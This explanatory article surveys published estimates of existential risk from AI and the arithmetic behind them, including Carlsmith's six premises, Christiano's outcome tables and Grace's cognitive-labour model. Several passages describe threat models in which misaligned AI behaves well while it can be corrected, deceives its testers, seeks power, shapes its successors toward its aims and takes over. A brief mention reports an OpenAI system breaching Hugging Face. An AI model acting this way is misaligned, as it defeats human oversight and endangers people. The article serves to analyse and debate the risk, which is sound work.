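# Judging AI existential risk to be serious but not certain: how the probabilities are reached, tested and used

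## What the middle position claims

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Some people who study the question think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds machines much smarter than humans. Others think the danger is so remote that it deserves little attention. Many AI safety researchers hold a middle position, that the probability is between several per cent and about a half and that people can still lower it.

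That position reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds.) The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

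Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that the figure is Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he rates the risk from today's models as low.

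A low risk now is compatible with more than one chance in ten of extinction by 2036, because the two ratings concern different AI systems. In a follow-up that RMF24's *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość?* reported, Hubinger said his worry is superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. He thinks this is coming faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

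Hubinger (2025) had explained the reasoning the previous November in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He called most current language models pretty well aligned but doubted that this would last. People can still read a transcript of what a model did and judge whether anything went wrong, but they lose that check once a system is smarter than they are. The misbehaviour that researchers have caught so far was also easy to catch, because the models wrote out their bad intentions in the working text they produce before answering.

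He most fears large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks that affect the real world, such as running a company. This training has barely begun. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that this route to misalignment would be catastrophic, a 10–15% chance that reward training would accidentally favour a misaligned character, and a 5–10% chance that training on text prediction alone would produce a misaligned system. By November 2025 he had cut the text prediction estimate to 1–5%, because larger models had continued to behave as predictors. Present models could be used to test that estimate, but his main worry did not change.

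### The argument for risk

The basic argument starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work and pursue goals over long periods. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its aims line by line, and they infer its aims from what it does. Its real aims may therefore differ from the intended ones in ways that no test has exposed. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term aim, so a capable system with the wrong aims has a reason to seek them and to behave well while people can still correct it. If it becomes powerful enough to win a conflict with humanity, people lose control of their future and may lose their lives.

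Each part of this has its doubters. Understanding AI's 2025 review *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that sceptics outside the AI industry tend to think superhuman AI is too far off to matter, while people inside it mostly accept that such systems will arrive and be powerful, and argue about their aims. The review itself considers the step about power the weak point, because a rogue system would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and people could ask rival AI systems for help. Hubinger answers part of this objection in the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He agrees that a single new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world, but argues that companies will probably use that model to design its successor, and that a misaligned model could shape the successor to share its aims and leave the takeover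 to a later generation.

### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values control the world, whether or not people survive. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. These outcomes overlap but are not the same. People might survive a takeover, and a human group could use AI to build a biological weapon that causes extinction without a takeover. "P(doom)" is popular shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though its exact meaning varies between speakers.

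Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It cannot be a measured failure rate like those engineers compile for aircraft, because nobody has a record of past civilisations that built superintelligence. Axios noted that inside a lab, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, spoke in conditional terms when he wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control *if* developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. He was not forecasting that they will. To turn a conditional probability into an overall one, multiply it by the probability of the condition. Suppose that superintelligence has a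 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and that it would have a 25% chance of killing everyone within that period if it did. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%, even if today's models pose no danger whatever. (The inputs are invented for illustration and are not Hubinger's.)

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins the two:

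new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% is giving it odds of 1 to 9. A finding that is four times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is safe would change those odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%.

### Three families of view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known proponents of the view that AI doom is nearly certain. As the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests, their near-certainty is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and they campaign for a global ban on building it.

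The middle position covers a wide range of probabilities. Besides Hubinger, it includes his employer's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September 2025 put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" while describing himself as relatively optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, is near the top of the range. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gave about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He did not claim the figure was precise, and offered it as a sign that several of the most basic debates about AI safety remain open.

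The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, puts the risk lower. Replying to a critic under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" and gave 1% to 40% as an example. On a podcast, he put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on what the term covers. None of the four men is confident in either direction, but they are not estimating quite the same event. Hubinger and Irving speak of everyone dying, MacAskill mainly of takeover, and Amodei of something he left vague.

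Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, is the person most readily associated with the near-zero family. MacAskill's critic used him in that same exchange as the stock example of a full takeover sceptic. Others in the family have different reasons. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz thought that a 0.38% chance of extinction, estimated by forecasters with good track records, was probably closer to the truth than the labs' numbers. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that many optimists point to nuclear power and the Y2K bug, where people fixed problems as they emerged and the predicted disasters never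 came.

### Why the middle is a claim of its own

Someone who puts the risk at 10% disagrees substantially with both camps, rather than splitting the difference between them. Let 95% stand for near-certain doom and 0.1% for near-zero risk. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so moving from 10% to 95% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19 ÷ (1/9), or 171. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, so moving from 10% down to 0.1% requires a ratio of (1/9) ÷ (1/999), or 111, in favour of safety.

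Those figures are hard to reach. Getting to 171 takes eight independent findings, each twice as probable if catastrophe is coming, since seven multiply only to 128. A person who holds 10% is therefore asserting that the evidence not yet counted in that 10% reaches neither figure. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute this, as would LeCun from the opposite side. Someone could still arrive near 10% merely by averaging (the geometric mean of the odds at 95% and at 0.1% gives a probability of 12%), but that person has no view about the evidence and so nothing to defend when either camp produces an argument.

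Nor does the point depend on taking 10% literally. If the honest answer is "somewhere from 5% to 20%", the ratio needed to reach 95% lies between 361 and 76, and the ratio needed to reach 0.1% lies between about 53 and 250. Across the whole middle family, though, the distances differ a good deal:

| Starting credence | Odds | Ratio needed to reach 95% | Ratio needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
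| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1,881 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 111 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 57 | 333 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 999 |

"The middle" is a fair name for this group of views, but the views at its edges are closer to a neighbouring camp than to each other. MacAskill's lower bound of 1% is much closer to the sceptics' estimates than to Yudkowsky's, and Irving's 50% is much closer to Yudkowsky's.

The same arithmetic helps to locate disagreements. Suppose the good behaviour of current models was 90% likely if no catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if one is, since weak systems would mostly behave well in either case. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5 in favour of safety, and a credence of 10% in catastrophe falls to about 7%. Hubinger and one commenter on his post agree that today's models behave well, but they disagree about the size of this ratio. Hubinger reasons much as in the example, and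 thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out the hard version of the alignment problem. The commenter thought it does a lot, and argued that older theories of AI doom deserve less trust because they predicted ruthless optimisers and what arrived was far more human-like.

### Serious, and still open

Calling the risk serious is a claim about expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. A 10% chance that all of the roughly 8 billion people alive will die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting the future generations who would never live. At 0.1%, the figure is still 8 million. A risk can therefore be serious but unlikely, and pointing out that humanity will probably survive does not contradict a 10% estimate.

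The middle position separately claims that catastrophe is not certain, partly because the premises are unsettled. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving allows that the companies' current plans could work, but finds it alarming that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Hubinger gives each of his three routes less than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe and considers it "quite plausible that this will just work out".

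The other ground is that people's choices affect the outcome. Irving expects actions over the next two to ten years to decide it. Coxon, though alarmed, drew some hope from what he called warning shots, meaning harmful or frightening AI incidents that fall short of catastrophe and may provoke a response. His example was from July 2026, when an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought such events made agreements among American labs more realistic, though he did not believe the world was on track to prevent a global race.

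Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that choices matter, since they think a ban would avert the outcome they predict. Unlike MacAskill, they think nothing less would be enough. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, a long list of technical and political measures that each help a little. But people who hold the middle position disagree among themselves about policy. Irving wants a pause in AI development now. MacAskill wants the option to slow down later, but has leaned towards thinking that faster progress at present is mildly good, partly because it would give society an earlier warning.

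An overall estimate is therefore partly a forecast of human behaviour. Irving told 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people could probably bring about a slowdown if they all agreed to it, but that getting them to agree would be hard. Someone who expects them to agree will give a lower estimate than someone who doesn't, even if both hold the same views about the technology.

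## Stating which outcome, by when, and on what assumptions

People often asked Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He thought the question had many versions with different answers, so in April 2023 he replied with a list of answers. In that list, he used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
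|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths from other causes; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

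The rows overlap, so their percentages cannot be added. The 11% for deaths in a takeover lies inside the 22%, and the 46% contains everything else on the list. Christiano could truthfully have given his p(doom) as 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. The 15% covers only the systems that people build themselves, and it was the only one of these figures he considered related to his day job. The 46% includes futures in which no AI system ever takes control. Subtracting the 20% for mass death from the 46% leaves 26 points, so in more than half of the futures he counted as ruined, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

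He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Changing the question could therefore affect his answer more than a change of mood, tripling it rather than doubling it.

The list is more than three years old, and Christiano has since given figures for nearer dates. On 9 September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he said in a podcast published on 16 November that takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

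The headline figure of 10% is more definite than what Christiano said. In ratio terms, 4% is closer to 10%, which is two and a half times as large, than to 1%, which is a quarter as large, so he could have said the same thing in September without changing his mind. But he also pointed to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, so some of the apparent rise is probably real.

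### Extinction, takeover or a bad future

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked his colleague Ryan Greenblatt for his p(doom) on a podcast. Greenblatt replied that it depended on how you "operationalize" it. According to the transcript on the Redwood Research blog, he started with misaligned takeover, which is only one of the possibilities.

Greenblatt defines takeover and extinction unusually precisely in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In a takeover, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and that no other human group controls, seize effectively all power. Power they gain by trading with people does not count if they largely keep their side of the deals. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead within 300 years. A person counts as dead if the AI systems alter them so drastically, without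 informed consent, that they become an extremely different person, but someone who agrees to have their brain scanned and run as software still counts as alive.

These clauses can change people's answers. Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator who debated Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, put the probability of doom by that year at "literally zero". He also gave a 5% chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by then. Anyone who regards the end of biological humanity as extinction would put Narayanan's p(doom) at 5%. On Greenblatt's definition, the answer depends on whether the people involved consented.

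Thresholds for mass death also vary. Christiano meant the death of more than half of humanity, while some expert panels ask about the death of 10%.

"Disempowerment" is even more open to interpretation. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer among the 59 who agreed to publication was 25%. One of them did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought that this might not make the future bad. The median therefore combines forecasts of different events, even though everyone answered the same question.

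### The deadline

Some deadlines are calendar dates, such as 2050 or 2100. Others are counted from an event, as with the ten years in Christiano's list, which begin when powerful AI arrives. This makes it easy to misread his figures as a fall. In 2023 he gave 22% for takeover, and in September 2026 he gave 15% for loss of control.

To compare them, the older figure needs a date. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023) gives his timelines as a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Suppose that those dates refer to the powerful AI in his list, that any takeover would follow soon after it arrived, and that an early arrival would be no more dangerous than a late one. His 2023 views then imply:

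takeover by 2030: 0.15 × 0.22 ≈ 3%

takeover by 2040: 0.40 × 0.22 ≈ 9%

His 2026 figure of 15% covers only the period to September 2029. On these rough assumptions, his estimate of the risk before 2030 has risen four- or fivefold, although the number he quotes has gone down. The estimate would still have risen even if the assumptions were quite wrong, for example because an early arrival would leave less time to prepare.

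A forecast for one period also does not determine the risk over another, because the annual risk may change. If the risk stayed at 4% a year, the chance of losing control within three years would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Christiano gave 15%, so he must expect the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first, averaging about 6% each if control has not already been lost. By contrast, a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year.

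### Whether anyone builds it

Conditional estimates and overall ones are easy to mix up, even when they come from the same person on the same day. In the November podcast, Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year, unless the industry slows. Dividing his 10% for takeover by this third would give a 30% risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives, but the two estimates rest on different assumptions. The third is conditional on no slowdown, while the 10% includes the possibility that developers take precautions. Constantin reports that Christiano put the risk at "significantly more than" 10% if they race ahead without them. Including the chance of a slowdown makes the probability of superintelligence within the year less than a third, which would raise the conditional risk above 30%. Systems short of superintelligence might also take over, which would lower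 it, so the conditional risk could be above or below 30%.

The third is the probability that a certain kind of system exists, though it is also easy to mistake for a probability of disaster. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the host's summary, a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". This estimate does not cover whether such systems would try to overthrow anyone.

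The same care makes the apparent gap between Christiano and the near-certain camp much smaller, though they still disagree. Suppose someone who gives a 95% chance of doom once superintelligence exists accepts Christiano's one-in-three chance that it arrives in the coming year if nobody slows down. Their chance of a superintelligence arriving that year and ending in catastrophe is then 0.95 × 1/3, or about 32%. Christiano's own figure on the same assumption is "significantly more than" 10%.

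### Whether people try to prevent it

Christiano's list assumed that people would do their best to prevent a catastrophe. In a follow-up comment, he put the chance that human-built AI systems take over at about 50% if people made no effort to avoid it, compared with 15% given the effort he expected. That effort would therefore prevent about 70% of such takeovers. If people never made the effort, he thought eventual takeover was more like 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

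He was uneasy about the 50% because "no effort" is hard to define. A company that wants to sell a good product will do some work on making it behave, and nobody has agreed whether that counts. He imagined a world in which developers sold AI systems to police forces and armies, which used them to enforce the law and win wars, but governments did not pass many new laws against AI.

The comment was a reply to someone who put the risk at 95% or more without effective intervention. This person then explained that they were assuming whatever people tried would prove insufficient, not that nobody would try. That condition alone accounts for much of the high estimate, since measures that fall short of the danger will usually fail to avert it. Christiano's 50% includes worlds where the problem turns out to be easy and ordinary commercial caution is enough, and the other person's condition excludes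 most of them.

Part of the gap was a real disagreement about the technology. Christiano felt he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be. He suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would raise the 22% to 44%.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's November lectures reports that Christiano considers takeover something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His estimate for a world without precautions has apparently stayed near a half since 2023. He also thinks the risk remains exceptionally high with realistic policy responses, but that phrase could mean 15% or 40%, so it is unclear how much he now expects precautions to help.

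### A worked conversion

In 2026 a commenter asked Shlegeris for his unconditional probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He answered with a different outcome, putting AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt's guess is that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an answer close to the one the commenter wanted:

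0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%

The 9% is the chance that AI takes over by 2036, within Shlegeris's ten years, and that extinction follows within the 300 years that Greenblatt's definition allows. Greenblatt has said that he imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years, but that full extinction could take considerably longer. The probability of extinction by 2036 through this route must therefore be lower than 9%, though neither man has said by how much. The figure also leaves out takeovers after 2036 and extinction by other means, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons.

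Extinction is only part of the expected death toll. Greenblatt guesses that in the 75% of takeovers that stop short of extinction, about 35% of people die on average. The expected death toll from a takeover is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half of everyone alive. With Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover, the expected loss is about 17% of the world's population, or 1.4 billion people. The same set of beliefs thus gives a 35% chance of AI takeover, a 9% chance of extinction and an expected loss of 17% of the population.

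This conversion depends heavily on the 25%, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He starts from the premise that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive might be enough. Training might leave them with a little concern for humans, or they might trade with other civilisations that have some. Greenblatt thinks such a motive is about 85% likely, with about a 20% chance that it would not be enough.

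After allowing for stronger motives and for partial survival, he puts extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want to kill people and about 5% for killing everyone to win or keep power, for a total of roughly a quarter.

A commenter under the notes accepted the structure of this argument but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the systems would care even a little about people. Their main reason was that developers who could instil that much concern would probably have prevented the takeover. Given Greenblatt's premise about indifferent systems, this implies extinction in at least 85% of takeovers. Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would then mean about a 30% chance of extinction, more than three times the earlier result, even though the estimated chance of takeover is the same.

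### False disagreements and hidden ones

Shlegeris's 35% and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% are for different outcomes. Hubinger was forecasting the death of everyone within a decade. Shlegeris's converted figure for everyone dying is slightly lower than Hubinger's, even before adjusting for the 300 years. If Hubinger shared Greenblatt's view of what follows a takeover, his 10% would require a takeover probability of at least 40%. He may instead think takeovers are less likely and more lethal.

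Similarly, one reader of Christiano's list, who put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80–90%, had believed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. By the reader's own definition, Christiano's figure was 46%. Another commenter put p(doom) at 60%, while Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put it at about 12%. Their estimates for extinction by 2050 were close, at 10% for the commenter and at least 9% for Buterin. They differ over what comes later and over bad futures that people survive.

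Matching numbers can be just as misleading. Suppose one person thinks takeover is 35% likely and would lead to extinction in a quarter of cases, while another thinks it is 10.5% likely and would lead to extinction in five-sixths of cases. Both put the risk of extinction at about 9%. Their estimates of how likely people are to lose control of the world differ more than threefold, but asking them only about extinction would not reveal this.

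How much this matters depends on the purpose. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does, because a takeover that spared everyone would still leave humanity without power and probably with a much worse future. Christiano likewise said that whether the chance of literal death is 10%, 50% or 90% matters, but makes little difference to his own priorities. Their argument is about what to work on, but anyone comparing forecasts, or checking later whether a forecaster was right, needs to know which event the number covers.

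### A complete estimate

An estimate that other people can compare and check needs a date of its own, an outcome, a deadline, and a statement of what it assumes about AI development and about prevention. One form of words is:

> As of [date], I put the probability of [outcome, with any threshold] by [deadline] at [number or range]. This estimate [allows for the chance that nobody builds the necessary AI / assumes that someone builds it by a stated date] and [allows for the precautions I expect / assumes no effort at prevention, with "no effort" defined].

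Christiano called his September figures "all-things-considered", so they allow for both the chance that nobody builds the necessary AI and the precautions he expected. His longer-range estimate, as of 9 September 2026, was a 15% probability that humanity would suffer a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control to AI by September 2029.

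## Breaking the risk into steps and estimating each

It is hard to judge directly how likely humanity is to lose control of its future. Smaller questions are easier, such as whether companies will want AI systems that make their own plans, and a forecaster can estimate several of them and combine the answers. The usual tool is the chain rule of probability, which extends the multiplication of conditional probabilities to any number of steps:

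P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Leaving out the "given" can change the answer a lot. Suppose each day of a weekend has a 50% chance of rain, but a wet Saturday makes a wet Sunday 80% likely. The chance of rain on both days is 50% × 80%, or 40%, whereas 50% × 50% would be only 25%.

Joseph Carlsmith, Katja Grace and Scott Alexander have each broken the risk down in enough detail for others to follow. They divide the problem into different steps, and their overall estimates range from 5% to 44%.

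### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote the most detailed of the three models while he worked at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds AI safety research. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

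He worries about systems that are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument depends on whether such a system would seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. A system that would seek power this way only in circumstances that never arise is aligned enough for practical purposes.

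| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
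| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility came from his forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He invited readers who disagreed to use their own number. He gave 80% to strong incentives because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be very useful, or even necessary, for much of the work people want AI to do. The other 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools do that work instead.

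Carlsmith found the third premise much harder to judge and gave it a probability of 40%. Developers search for systems that score well on measured behaviour, but they don't directly control the objectives that produce it, so he expected full alignment to be very difficult. Practical alignment might be easier, since training strongly against visible power-seeking could help a lot. A dangerous system also has to look good enough to release, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system deceived its testers. But a company might misjudge how well it could control a profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because of competition.

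If dangerous systems are tempting to release, he thinks some of them will probably do great harm, because some developers will be less careful than others and their rivals will feel pressure to keep up. He put the probability at 65% rather than higher because he expected smaller accidents to come first, giving people a chance to respond, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid disasters that do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

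Even a disaster that large would fall far short of ending human control. A system seeking power may need computing hardware, money, labour and secrecy, and people would try to deny it all of them. A frightening failure could also provoke product recalls, new laws or an international ban. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. These defences could fail if AI improves too quickly for institutions to keep up, or if safer systems cost too much to compete. Misaligned systems might also behave well for a long time after release, until seeking power was worth the risk. Carlsmith put the chance that such a disaster would lead to complete disempowerment at 40%.

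Carlsmith had not thought much about the last premise. Someone could reject it by supposing that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the same good things. Carlsmith doubts this. If programmers made an AI system try to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent would not lead it to discover that it ought to win.

The whole calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

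Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, for instance because somebody builds such a system out of scientific curiosity. He left out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI that does what they want, or by misaligned systems that don't seek power. The 5% therefore covers a much narrower set of catastrophes than a p(doom) does.

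He also asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Using his low-end credences for every step gave a total of about 1%, and using his high-end credences gave about 40%. The range is this wide because the six credences are multiplied. An average (geometric mean) of 61% per step gives his 5%, but 46% gives 1% and 86% gives 40%. Partly because some critics think that long chains of steps push estimates too low, he recast the argument as three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

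### Revisions and disagreements

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his total to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the premises, but faster AI progress could hardly explain the revision by itself. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, with his other credences unchanged, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, or about 10% with the two extra percentage points for other scenarios. He had therefore probably become more pessimistic about at least one later step. *AI Probability Trees* summarizes the six credences and notes that he no longer fully endorses them.

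On 3 November 2025, Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In the same post, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for preventing this, and the work had made him more pessimistic. The plan was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. The second option would mean relying on systems that people had little experience with and whose work they could not fully check, while companies and governments raced each other.

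"Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and this time he set no deadline. The statement fits his figure of more than 10% by 2070, but we can't tell from it whether his estimate has risen since 2022.

His six credences are still useful because they let other people say exactly where they disagree. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reported that the forecasting company Good Judgment had put his argument to superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. As a group, they gave the six premises 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

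The first three of the superforecasters' numbers multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that people would have strong reasons to build powerful AI and would find the dangerous kind much easier to make. They were also far more confident that people would contain it, and less sure that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%, against his 5%, but these totals alone don't show that they rated some of the steps more likely than he did. (Their six group figures multiply to only 0.2%, a discrepancy that can arise when someone combines a group's answers one question at a time.)

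### Grace's cognitive labour

Carlsmith's premises are either true or false, but Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought the outcome would depend on how much AI there is, how much of it pursues its own goals, and how many of those goals are bad. Her 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference, *Will AI end everything?*, started with a simpler argument: there will be very smart AI, it will have goals, the goals will be bad, and so the future will be bad. She didn't think this argument worked, because the world could contain some smart AI systems with bad goals and still defeat them.

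Grace instead measures cognitive labour, meaning useful thinking that serves some goal, such as writing an email or working out where to put a foot. People do about 8 billion years of thinking every year, spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain. AI could produce vastly more and distribute it very unequally. It could also create new agents, systems that direct this labour according to values of their own. Grace thought either change could be disruptive, but that things could get very scary if most of the new labour went to agents with bad goals. She still thinks in these terms, and in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026) she called AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor".

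Since she expected AI labour to exceed human labour many times over, Grace ignored the human supply and estimated how the new supply would be divided. These were her guesses:

- Agents account for 28% of AI labour. Businesses will pay for systems that can pursue a goal unsupervised, but only up to a point. A couple who hire a wedding planner don't usually want the planner to try to fix the family's problems so that the seating plan works better.
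- Agents can spend 50% of their own effort on their own goals. They have to spend the rest on useful work, or people may stop running them.
- Agents also gain control of 20% of the labour done by AI tools that have no goals.
- Half of the agents' goals are bad. She was very unsure about this one, because AI might learn human values quite accurately, but a system with other aims might also behave well in training so that people keep running it.

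Her figures fit together as follows:

labour that agents use for their own goals: 0.28 × 0.50 + 0.72 × 0.20 ≈ 28%

labour that serves bad goals: 0.28 × 0.50 ≈ 14%

The two terms in the first line are almost equal, at 14% and 14.4%. On these guesses, about half of the labour that serves bad goals comes from ordinary tools that agents have managed to control. A forecast based only on how many AI systems have bad goals would leave out that half.

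The 14% is an average share of labour, so it could correspond to very different risks. If every possible future had exactly 14% of its AI labour serving bad goals, all of them might be safe. If a fifth of futures had 70% and the rest had none, the average would still be 14%, but the chance of disaster could be around 20%. The risk also depends on what share of labour goes toward making the long-term future go well. People spend most of their thinking on other things, so even a small share serving bad goals could be larger.

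Grace therefore built a second version that gave each quantity a range of possible values. It also included a guess for the labour that serves good futures, which she did not explain in the talk. More labour went to bad futures than to good ones in 27% of the resulting worlds. She then lowered her estimate to about 18% for two reasons. The first is that agents with different bad goals would hinder each other, while people who wanted a good future might be working towards roughly the same goal. The second is that power depends on things other than thinking. For example, if the law lets humans but not AI systems own property, the money that AI systems earn goes to people.

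Her overall probability of doom was 19%. She had settled on it that morning and warned the audience that she might change it the next day. By doom she mainly meant humans losing the long-term future to AI, whether or not it killed them.

*AI Probability Trees* records a different breakdown from an interview with her. She gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI tools would let a civil service department run with a hundredth of its staff. She then gave 70% for agentic AI controlling most AI tools, 90% for the agents achieving their goals, and 50% for most AI-controlled resources serving bad ones. If each answer assumes the ones before it, they multiply to about 16%. (She also gave a 25% chance that policy would delay AI by ten years and thought such a delay would remove 30% of the badness, which brings the total down to about 15%.)

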